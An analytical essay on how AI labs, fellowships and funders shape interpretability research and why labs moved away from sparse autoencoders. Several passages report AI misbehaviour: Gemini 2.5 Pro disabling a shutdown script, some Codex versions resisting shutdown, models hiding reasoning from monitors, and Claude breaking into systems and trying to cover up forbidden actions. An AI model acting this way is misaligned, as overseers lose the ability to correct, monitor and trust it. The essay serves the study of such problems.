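Rocket and colleagues at MATS warned that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the whole field, since MATS had about 60 scholars and they estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers. Interpretability featured in 52% of that winter's presentations, and they planned to reduce its share. MATS therefore influences the field's direction independently of the labs, in this case away from interpretability.

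A survey question put to the same cohort suggests that MATS displaced only a modest amount of self-directed research. Asked what they would have done that winter without the program, about 24% expected to have done AI safety research alone, and another 13% with a mentor. Others would have taken classes or worked at ordinary technology companies. These answers are guesses, but they imply that for many of the projects, there was no independent research for a lab mentor to redirect.

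### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced its own fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would not officially be employees. It said it was starting the programme because supporting newcomers had already sped up progress towards "our AI safety priorities" and because safe AI needed a diversity of perspectives. By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part, but only some of them worked on interpretability, which is one of the fellowship's several research areas.

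| | MATS, autumn 2026 | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 4 months |
| Stipend | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week |
| Compute | $8,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Mentors | From many organisations, including all three labs | From Anthropic |
| Who proposes projects | Usually the mentor | Anthropic's mentors, with fellows choosing and shaping them |
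| Later employment | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security | More than 35% joined Anthropic |

Anthropic's stipend is about $16,700 a month, more than three times what MATS pays in cash. The compute budget matters as much as the stipend for interpretability research. If an H100 chip costs $3 an hour, $15,000 buys 5,000 hours, enough to run the reinforcement learning for a Natural Language Autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B eight times. Few people without an institution could pay for one run.

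Fellows work on questions that fit Anthropic's research priorities, but Anthropic has said they mainly use outside infrastructure, such as open-source models and public interfaces. Outsiders could therefore repeat much of their work, including the persona vectors project. Anthropic says that over 65% of fellows have published something from the fellowship. One of those projects was the open-source library for circuit tracing.

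The programme is also an important hiring channel. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. The prospect of an offer gives fellows a reason to choose projects that Anthropic's researchers will value.

MATS alumni work in a wider range of places. MATS lists more than 200 of them at organisations that include the three labs, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), RAND and several nonprofits, but doesn't give a separate figure for the labs. Of about 50 people Nanda had mentored by July 2025, seven were at frontier AI companies, according to an interview with 80,000 Hours. In a small follow-up of scholars who had stayed on after the main programme in spring 2024, MATS found that 33% were doing independent research about five months later.

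About 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations, including Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs, which have all done interpretability research. Lab mentors have therefore helped to train the founders of organisations that now compete with the labs for people and ideas. Two alumni who answered a 2024 MATS survey were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its capabilities, and many safety researchers would regret that choice.

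### Grants and the funders behind them

Philanthropic grants let some researchers work without a lab's money. A grant funded Robert Huben's work on the outside team's 2023 SAE paper, and Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, paid for SAEBench. A grant doesn't usually come with a mentor who makes the decisions, so these researchers had more say over their work than a fellow on a pitched project.

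But funders also have preferences. Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that the number of scholars MATS could admit depended on its funding, which depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for that round's mentors. A donor who admires a well-known lab researcher can therefore increase the number of people working on that researcher's agenda without the lab spending anything.

The funders and the people they fund also know one another well. Nathan Labenz interviewed MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Labenz had personally donated to MATS and recommended it to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder. MATS also sponsored the podcast. Labenz disclosed all this and joked about the circular flow of money. One MATS alumnus is a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants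 to individual researchers.

Mentors and career prospects seem to draw people to MATS more than the stipend does. Alumni told Rocket and colleagues that they would have taken part for $2,160 a month on average, less than half the $4,800 that the next cohort received, and 35% would have taken part unpaid. However, they answered after seeing what the programme had done for them.

### Problem lists and fads

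A list of open problems can influence people who never meet its author. The best-known such list in interpretability is Nanda's "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", which he published in instalments from December 2022 to January 2023. He rated the problems by difficulty and suggested ways to start, so a beginner with one chip could pick something feasible. He wrote it as an outsider, after leaving Anthropic and before joining Google DeepMind, though he had learned the field at a lab.

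Two of its main topics were small models trained on algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition, and circuits made up of a language model's attention heads and layers. By September 2025, Nanda was telling newcomers that both had been fads, meaning lines of research that are popular for a year or so, make some progress, run into limits and fade. He no longer recommended studying the small models because researchers already knew they could sometimes understand such models, and he doubted that more detailed findings would apply to real models. He also thought that finding another circuit was no longer enough, and that researchers needed to use it to discover something less obvious about the model.

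He expected the third fad he named to be more controversial. He thought too many papers, including some of his own, made small improvements to SAEs or simply tried them on another task. He still encouraged people to use SAEs as tools for investigating strange behaviour. He also recommended work on attribution graphs, models that researchers have deliberately given a hidden goal, and the interpretability of reasoning models, which he thought the field was neglecting.

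His warning shows that a popular list can go out of date without newcomers noticing. They see many papers on a topic and can't easily tell that experienced researchers have lost interest in it. Someone with a mentor at a lab hears about the change much sooner than someone working alone from a three-year-old list.

For a first project, Nanda suggests extending an existing paper, because having good ideas takes much longer to learn than running experiments. Later, he says, researchers should write down at least 20 ideas, score them, and compare their scores with a mentor's. He also suggests predicting what a mentor will say before each meeting and studying the differences. This is a sensible way to learn judgement quickly, but it also teaches newcomers to share their mentors' preferences. Nanda presents his views as nudges rather than instructions and tells readers to ignore them if they believe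 in something else.

### Careers in both directions

Nanda has moved from a lab to independent research and back to a lab. After leaving Anthropic in 2022, he appeared as an independent researcher in the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability*. By September 2023 he was at Google DeepMind, according to The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. He told 80,000 Hours that he had expected to be an individual researcher there but ended up running the team "by accident", because its leader stepped down a few months after he arrived. If nobody expected him to lead when he was hired, DeepMind could not have hired him for the agenda he would set as leader.

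Arthur Conmy first became known for work done outside the labs. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated circuit discovery, which researchers had done by hand. Their algorithm goes through a model's internal connections one at a time, replaces what each carries with activations from a different prompt, and removes the connection if the output hardly changes. The remaining connections form the candidate circuit. Conmy listed no institution on that paper, then joined Google DeepMind and moved to Anthropic in June 2026.

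At DeepMind, Conmy moved from automated circuit discovery to SAEs and Gemma Scope 2, and the Conmy stream at MATS tests how well interpretability techniques work on safety problems. DeepMind gained a capable researcher but did not make automated circuit discovery its main line of work.

In summer 2023, Nina Panickssery was a MATS scholar under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and the project produced a steering method called contrastive activation addition. Panickssery then joined Anthropic and has since mentored MATS scholars, according to MATS. Because Panickssery worked on the method before joining Anthropic but with a mentor from there, it is hard to credit the method to independent research or the lab alone.

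Several authors of Anthropic's July 2026 paper on the Jacobian lens had also published elsewhere first:

- Wes Gurnee was a doctoral student at MIT, where he used probes to show that language models represent places and dates.
- Subhash Kantamneni was also at MIT and compared SAEs with simpler probes.
- Anna Soligo was at Imperial College London and helped to produce emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

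All three had written papers with Nanda before that. Their earlier work shows that Anthropic drew on people trained by universities and outside programmes. But none of it was about averaging Jacobians, so it isn't evidence that they brought the central idea with them.

Some researchers leave the labs and don't return, and some outsiders mentored by lab staff take jobs elsewhere. Tom McGrath left Google DeepMind and co-founded the start-up Goodfire. Joseph Bloom, who started the SAELens library, went from Nanda's MATS stream to the UK government's AISI.

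### Do labs redirect outsiders or acquire their ideas?

These careers can be interpreted in two ways. Mentoring and the prospect of a job may lead outsiders to work on what the labs want. Or the labs may get new ideas by hiring the people who had them, which makes those people's earlier work look like the labs' own.

The job market gives some support to the first. MATS's types of researcher include "connectors", who define new research agendas, and "iterators", who develop existing ones through experiments. The Cognitive Revolution reports that safety organisations have historically wanted iterators most, although this is beginning to change as AI agents take over more of the engineering. Newcomers who want a job have therefore had good reason to extend someone else's agenda. Mentors also help decide who gets hired. When MATS surveyed 123 alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped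 them, 32 mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, and 21 a reference from their mentor. People who had done well were probably more likely to reply.

Kidd compares MATS to an index fund that spreads its bets across many theories of how to make AI safe, and its mentors disagree with one another. This gives some reason to doubt that pressure to please mentors narrows the field, since mentors who want different things push fellows in different directions. The pressure would narrow the field only if most of the mentors in one area shared an agenda.

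Dates could help show whether labs redirect researchers or acquire their ideas. If labs redirect researchers, researchers should switch on entering a programme to topics their mentors were already working on. If labs acquire ideas, a lab should start a line of work only after hiring someone who had published on it. Records of who pitched each project and which proposals fellows gave up would be better evidence than dates.

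The best test of whether MATS moves researchers towards the labs' topics would compare what the last few applicants admitted and the first few rejected worked on over the next two years. MATS mentors rank their applicants, make offers to the highest and put others on a waiting list, so people on either side of the cutoff should be about equally able. If only the admitted group moved towards the labs' topics, the programme probably caused the change. MATS has the applications and rankings needed for this study.

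We can still learn something without those records from one project whose origin is documented. In June 2026, Anthropic published a note on turn-averaged SAEs by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, from its fellows programme. Anthropic's researchers often look for the SAE features that are active in a worrying conversation, but an ordinary SAE produces a separate set for every token. If 50 features are active at each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens gives 50,000 activations to interpret, many of them about punctuation or word choice. The team trained an SAE on the residual stream averaged over each whole reply, which reduces the 50,000 activations to 50.

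They tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B. In one conversation, the assistant said the highest number below 100 with no 9 in it was 95; the correct answer is 88. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the turn-averaged features described a turn more completely 77% of the time. The turn-averaged features were worse for identifying a particular turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because ordinary features often capture exact phrases.

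Almost everything about the choice of topic suggests that it came from the lab. The problem arose in Anthropic's own audits, including the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where its staff had tried another workaround. Anthropic already used SAEs, and the idea of averaging came from earlier work such as persona vectors, which fellows had also led. Anthropic doesn't trace any part of the project to something a fellow had been doing before. This supports the first interpretation as far as the choice of problem is concerned. It doesn't show that anyone gave up a different project or that hopes of a job influenced the choice, and the note is Anthropic's own account.

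Natural Language Autoencoders are a counterexample within the same programme, since Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version while a fellow. A fellow can evidently be given a lab's general problem and still find an original solution. Hiring is weaker evidence for the second interpretation than it might seem. Hoagy Cunningham joined Anthropic after leading the outside work on SAEs, but Anthropic had been working on SAEs without him. Conmy and Cunningham both fit the simpler explanation that labs hire people who have shown they can do good research, whether or not the labs want their particular ideas.

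### Is the community too closed?

Critics worry more about how few people are involved across all the fellowships than about any one fellowship. Celia Ford argued in Transformer, a publication about AI, that researchers worried about existential risk had built their own intellectual ecosystem, escaping academia's baggage but perhaps also losing some of its strengths. One of those strengths is review by strangers, whereas a MATS fellow may get a topic, a supervisor, feedback and a job reference from people who already know and agree with one another.

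Readers who ran or knew the programmes disagreed about how serious this is. One who runs an AI safety programme thought the field put too much emphasis on fast progress within its existing paradigm and too little on checking its assumptions. This reader recalled a surge of interpretability teams in 2021 at AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, and blamed the attention Chris Olah's work had received. Another reader doubted that anyone could be fully independent of a company, university or funder unless they could support themselves financially, and recommended combining small grants with unrelated paid work.

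Others thought the criticism was out of date. They pointed out that most MATS scholars publish at major conferences, where outsiders review their papers, and that the UK's AISI had made a big effort to involve traditional academics. AISI could fund only half the projects it wanted to through its £15 million grant programme. One reader also doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison.

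The argument that labs compromise these researchers' independence is strongest for the choice of research questions, because a conference reviewer can reject a bad paper on SAEs but can't make the researchers study something else. The claim that lab mentors suppress criticism is weaker, since lab researchers supervised both SAEBench and the MATS project that criticised Activation Oracles.

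## When labs change course, do outsiders move first, follow or stay?

Outsiders moved away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) about two months before the first lab did. In January 2025 a team based mainly at Stanford reported that simpler methods beat SAEs at steering a model and at recognising concepts. Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority that March, after running its own tests. DeepMind and then Anthropic later demoted the older aim of reverse-engineering whole models, but several outside groups kept pursuing it.

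### Simple methods beat SAEs

Until then, researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations. In 2024, two groups had tested whether SAEs were useful for anything else. Chaudhary and Geiger found that SAE features separated geographical facts in GPT-2 small less cleanly than ordinary neurons did. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make a model forget knowledge about bioweapons by holding the related features at fixed values, but other methods worked better.

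Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made a much broader comparison. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features and set two tasks on Gemma 2 models. In the first, a method had to steer the model towards a concept while it followed an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

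score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response marked 1, 2 and 2 scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½), or 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept into a response that makes no sense.

The second task was to recognise texts that express a concept. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

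| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Recognising concepts (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt, or asking a language model to judge | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the AxBench team | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
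| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

The two SAE rows show that much of the failure at recognition came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used examples to choose the feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They also acknowledged that the automatic labels were often shallow, describing particular words when a feature might represent something more abstract. But counting words did almost as well as the features chosen with examples, so the recognition task was not very demanding. Using examples to choose features did not improve steering, though SAEs did steer better than linear probes.

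In February, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested recognition under harder conditions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets, each posing a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had run on the front page, and trained probes to answer from a model's activations. An SAE probe reads a few SAE features instead of the raw activation. If the features match real concepts, the probe should need fewer examples and make fewer errors when the data is poor. The researchers therefore tried training sets as small as two examples, very unequal classes, labels with up to half flipped, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

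For a fair comparison, one study modeled a researcher who tries several ordinary methods, keeps whichever does best on held-back examples, and uses it on new ones. The study then added SAE probes to the choices. With plenty of data, this researcher would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average than without the option. SAEs gave no consistent benefit in any of the difficult conditions either.

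A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" shows what went wrong. It identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it responded only to the English phrase.

Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a possible reason. SAE probes that read a whole text beat ordinary probes that read only its last token on 19.6% of datasets, but on only 8.7% once the ordinary probes could read the whole text too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the same thing happened repeatedly during the project. It also admits that the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their negative result more believable.

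### How far did DeepMind follow?

DeepMind's interpretability team had been running a similar test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as an informal progress update. They trained probes to detect users who wanted help with something harmful, then tested the probes on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the probes' training data.

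Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. A probe with one SAE feature could not fit its training examples. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when applied to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information useful for the task.

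SAEs did help in one way, by exposing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. A probe could have learned these differences instead of harmfulness. Smith and colleagues thought they could have found them without SAEs, given more time.

In the update, the team announced that it would stop prioritizing basic SAE research. It planned to compare versions of a model and to study reasoning models and models deliberately trained to deceive. The team called its own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own" and cited three other studies as further reasons.

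| Study | What it tested | Connection to DeepMind's team |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues, 2024 | Making a model forget | Arthur Conmy was an author |
| Wu and colleagues, January 2025 | Steering and recognising concepts | Thanked Neel Nanda for suggestions |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 | Probing | Nanda was senior author, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan an adviser |

The outside evidence therefore mattered to DeepMind, but only *AxBench* had no DeepMind author. The MIT doctoral students Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels led the probing study through MATS, in Nanda's stream, so Nanda was helping outsiders test a method while his own DeepMind team tested it. By December, Engels was writing with that team. DeepMind would probably have reached the same decision without *AxBench*, though perhaps later and with less confidence.

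Smith's group speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but still recommended them for investigating strange behaviour that nobody can yet describe. DeepMind itself released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, argue that *AxBench* had underrated SAEs. They labelled Gemma Scope features by matching them to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They then kept the 50 best matches for a given forum and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. Steering came close to LoRA's score in *AxBench*, although prompting still did better. Because they tested concepts for which they had already found a good feature, the result shows that SAEs contain some useful steering directions, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may still find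 no good feature for it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is more damaging. It created artificial data from known features, as Conjecture had in 2022, and trained four modern kinds of SAE on it. Three of them explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, so an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features.

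### What DeepMind does instead

On December 1, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that DeepMind's team, which had already given up SAEs, no longer aimed for a complete account of how a network computes its answers. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as models that behave differently when someone is testing them. It then chooses a measurable version of that problem in a current model, called a proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first.

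One of their examples hardly involves interpretability in the usual sense. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down when it asked for the next one. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion over two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

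Some versions of OpenAI's coding model Codex occasionally resisted even with that instruction. DeepMind's researchers could not investigate why, because OpenAI's models are closed to competing labs as well as to independent researchers.

Nanda and colleagues gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that models had become more interesting to study, since they could now detect when they were being tested, exploit faults in their training and pursue goals over many steps. The second was that progress in reverse-engineering them had been disappointing. Each time researchers enlarged an SAE, it captured concepts that smaller ones had missed, with no sign that the remaining error would disappear. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part was doing. The team regretted spending much of 2024 on SAE designs that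 improved reconstruction, because it learned little from six months of that work about whether SAEs were useful.

DeepMind also cited Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. By DeepMind's reading, the best direction for suppressing the model's awareness that it was being tested came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, despite years of work on SAEs.

DeepMind's team still pursues the older aim of reverse-engineering, which the post describes as "one bet among several". The team still uses SAEs to discover things it was not looking for. It also allows research out of pure curiosity, but aims to check after about two weeks whether the work is leading anywhere. The post reports disagreement within the team about how much of this work to do.

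DeepMind's post credits people who made the same points earlier, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Potts from outside the labs, and Jack Lindsey and Samuel Marks from Anthropic. Academics were also moving toward this view. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper that drew on a workshop at ICML in 2025, argues that researchers should judge explanations partly by what people can do with them. DeepMind's announcement made this view more prominent, but outsiders had already argued for it.

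The labs also disagreed with one another. Four days after DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defended trying to understand networks fully.

### Anthropic's turn

Anthropic announced its own change a year later, on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, for most of its history, the company's interpretability team had mainly tried to break models into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research that might help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

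The team's two practical priorities are now to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its answers or written reasoning, and to find out why a model did something unwanted. The team also continues basic research into how models think and generalise, but no longer expects to do all of this by listing a model's smallest parts. Lindsey describes new work that looks at models at different levels of abstraction. The Jacobian lens and Natural Language Autoencoders, both from 2026, fit that description because they give a rough account of what an activation contains without tracing the whole computation.

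Anthropic's reasons come largely from its newest models. Companies check for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, which works only if the model writes down the thinking that matters. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also had to explain incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it was not allowed to take, and investigators wanted to know what the model had been thinking at the time.

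DeepMind may have influenced Anthropic, but Anthropic had also influenced DeepMind. Lindsey, Marks and three other Anthropic researchers had commented on drafts of DeepMind's 2025 post, which used Lindsey's work on Sonnet 4.5 as its main example.

### Which reasons can outsiders check?

An outsider deciding whether to follow the labs needs to know which of their reasons rest on public evidence.

| Reason for the turn | Can outsiders check it? |
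|---|---|
| Simple methods match or beat SAEs | Yes, using Gemma or Llama and the SAEs already released for them |
| Larger SAEs still leave much unexplained | Yes, though training very large ones is expensive |
| Models now behave in ways worth investigating | Partly, in open models or in ones trained to have a hidden goal |
| Models reason more without writing it down | Partly; for Mythos 5.2 they depend on Anthropic's results |
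| Models have done harmful things that need explaining | Mostly not, because the activations and full records are inside the company |

The case against SAEs is the easiest to check, and outsiders helped make it. The case for investigating incidents is harder for them to check. For example, an October 9, 2026 report listed on Anthropic's *Alignment* page described unintended actions during the company's evaluations and its internal use of Claude. Outsiders can read such a report, but they can't look for similar incidents that Anthropic left out.

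Anthropic's reasons may still be right. OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra supports the concern about written reasoning, and neither company gains much by announcing that its models are becoming harder to monitor. But the evidence is a stronger reason for Anthropic to work on incidents than for a university to do so.

### Who still wants to understand the whole network?

Some of the strongest advocates of the older aim work at Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), chief executive Eric Ho compared current AI training to growing a tree by pouring fertiliser on it. Goodfire wants engineers to be able to find a fault inside a model, trace it to the training data and repair it, much as programmers debug software.

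Ho mainly argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things. Biologists have imperfect measurements, whereas a researcher with a model's weights can observe every number in it and repeat any experiment. Networks also contain more order than expected. Goodfire found that activations in Evo 2, a model of DNA, encode a species' place on the tree of life. Language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. The study Ho cites for that result is by Kantamneni, whose other paper found little use for SAEs, so researchers can lose faith in SAEs without giving up on understanding networks.

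The weakness in this argument is that seeing everything inside a model has not been enough to understand it so far. In January 2026 the nonprofit Alignment Research Center published a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted. Goodfire replies that the field is young and tiny; Ho guessed in 2025 that it had fewer than 150 full-time researchers.

Goodfire's most distinctive method, parameter decomposition, came from people who had helped start research on SAEs. Lee Sharkey, who led Conjecture's 2022 report, was at Apollo Research with Lucius Bushnaq in January 2025 (Sharkey et al.). They and Dan Braun developed the method there and continued working on it at Goodfire.

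An SAE splits up activations, which are the results of a computation. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights, which carry it out. Researchers write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. The method learns which pieces matter for each input by switching off the others and checking that the output stays the same. Training favours sets of pieces in which only a few matter at a time.

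Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its weight matrix has rows (2, 0) and (2, 3). We can split the matrix into a piece with rows (2, 0) and (2, 0), which sends twice the first input to both outputs, and a piece with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), which sends three times the second input to the second output. For the input (1, 0), the layer produces (2, 2). Switching off the second piece doesn't change this output, so the model used only the first piece on this input. We could split the matrix in countless other ways, but most would need both pieces for nearly every input.

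Parameter decomposition is attractive because its pieces add up to the actual network. An SAE always leaves some of an activation unexplained, and nobody knows whether the model uses the features the SAE has found. Parameter decomposition avoids the first problem by design, and the switching-off test addresses the second. But the method is hard to scale. The early experiments used very small networks, and training gets harder as the number of weights to account for grows. Researchers also have to show that people can understand the pieces, which could add up exactly and still make no sense.

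Nick Cammarata, another Goodfire researcher, returned to an even older idea in October 2026, arguing that most neurons are legible, meaning that people can work out what they respond to. This challenges the reason researchers took up SAEs, which was that single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's 2023 ratings of neurons in a one-layer model had supported that view. Larger models could be different, but given the older result, the burden of proof is on Cammarata. If the argument holds up, much of the effort that labs and outsiders put into SAEs was unnecessary.

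Academics have their own research programme in causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger, Potts and colleagues have developed since 2021. It defines what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before adding the third. The researcher runs it on 4 + 5 + 6, takes the activation that should hold the 9, and puts it into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 12, which is 9 + 3. Causal abstraction thus makes the activation patching described earlier a precise test of a claim about the whole computation.

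Geiger and Potts also co-wrote *AxBench*, so the same outsiders supplied early evidence against SAEs and kept working on deep explanations. In August 2025, Potts urged the field to "double down on really deep theoretical work" and to rely less on AI safety as its purpose. He also wanted the field to improve real models more often, which is close to DeepMind's position. The two camps disagree more about how long to wait for explanations to become useful than about whether they should be useful.

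### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

A lab may already want some of the work that other labs have set aside. By autumn 2026, OpenAI had spent months discussing a possible acquisition of or partnership with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

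If OpenAI adopts that work, outsiders will have led a lab back towards an aim that its competitors had made a lower priority. But talks alone don't show adoption, since a company can buy a start-up for its staff or products and then drop its research. We also can't infer from Altman's interest what OpenAI's own interpretability researchers thought of the work.

Goodfire is independent only in the wide sense, as a company with investors, including Anthropic. Cammarata used to work at OpenAI, where the Circuits thread first set out the aim of explaining networks neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit. An acquisition by OpenAI would return both the researcher and the idea to the company they came from. It would also let one lab decide whether Goodfire's later results became public.

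### Should outsiders follow the labs?

DeepMind's researchers think outsiders should adopt their approach. Nanda and colleagues point out that prompting, probes and steering need less computing power than training SAEs, and that new behaviour appears faster than anyone can study it. If dangerous AI arrives within a few years, work that takes ten to become useful will be too late. Outsiders have already succeeded with this kind of project. Anthropic, for example, audited Claude using Goodfire's method of amplifying the differences between two models.

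Following the labs also has drawbacks. In its post, DeepMind does not recommend GPT-2 small or toy models as default settings, and it asks for a stronger justification from anyone who studies them. Those are the models that a person with one chip can examine most completely. Labs also have earlier access to the behaviour that DeepMind wants people to investigate, so an outsider who chases the newest problem will often repeat work that a lab has finished but not published.

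One reader of DeepMind's post objected that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* similarly argues that if researchers have to beat simple methods on a measurable task, the work that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works. DeepMind replies that most researchers already favour curiosity-driven projects, so the next person to join the field will do more good on a practical one.

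That reply was about the field in December 2025, and even then its authors found it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering was overcrowded. Anthropic, which employed about a third of the world's mechanistic interpretability researchers in 2024, has since changed course as well. With fewer people at the labs working on reverse-engineering, each outsider who stays with it adds more. Someone who accepted DeepMind's argument in 2025 could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion now.

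The best choice depends mainly on access to the labs' models. Researchers without it have little to gain from specialising in incidents inside Claude or GPT, but they can do useful practical work on monitoring, because open models also reason and can recognise when they are being tested. Groups with long-term funding, such as university departments and perhaps Goodfire, have the best reason to stay with the older aim, since they can wait longer than 18 months for a result.

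Researchers who stay should still compare their methods with simpler ones, as *AxBench* and the MIT study did for SAEs. Researchers spent well over a year refining SAEs before many of them made comparisons with a linear probe. Parameter decomposition is at an earlier stage, and anyone with one chip and a small open model could help test whether it reveals something that probing, prompting or inspecting neurons would miss.
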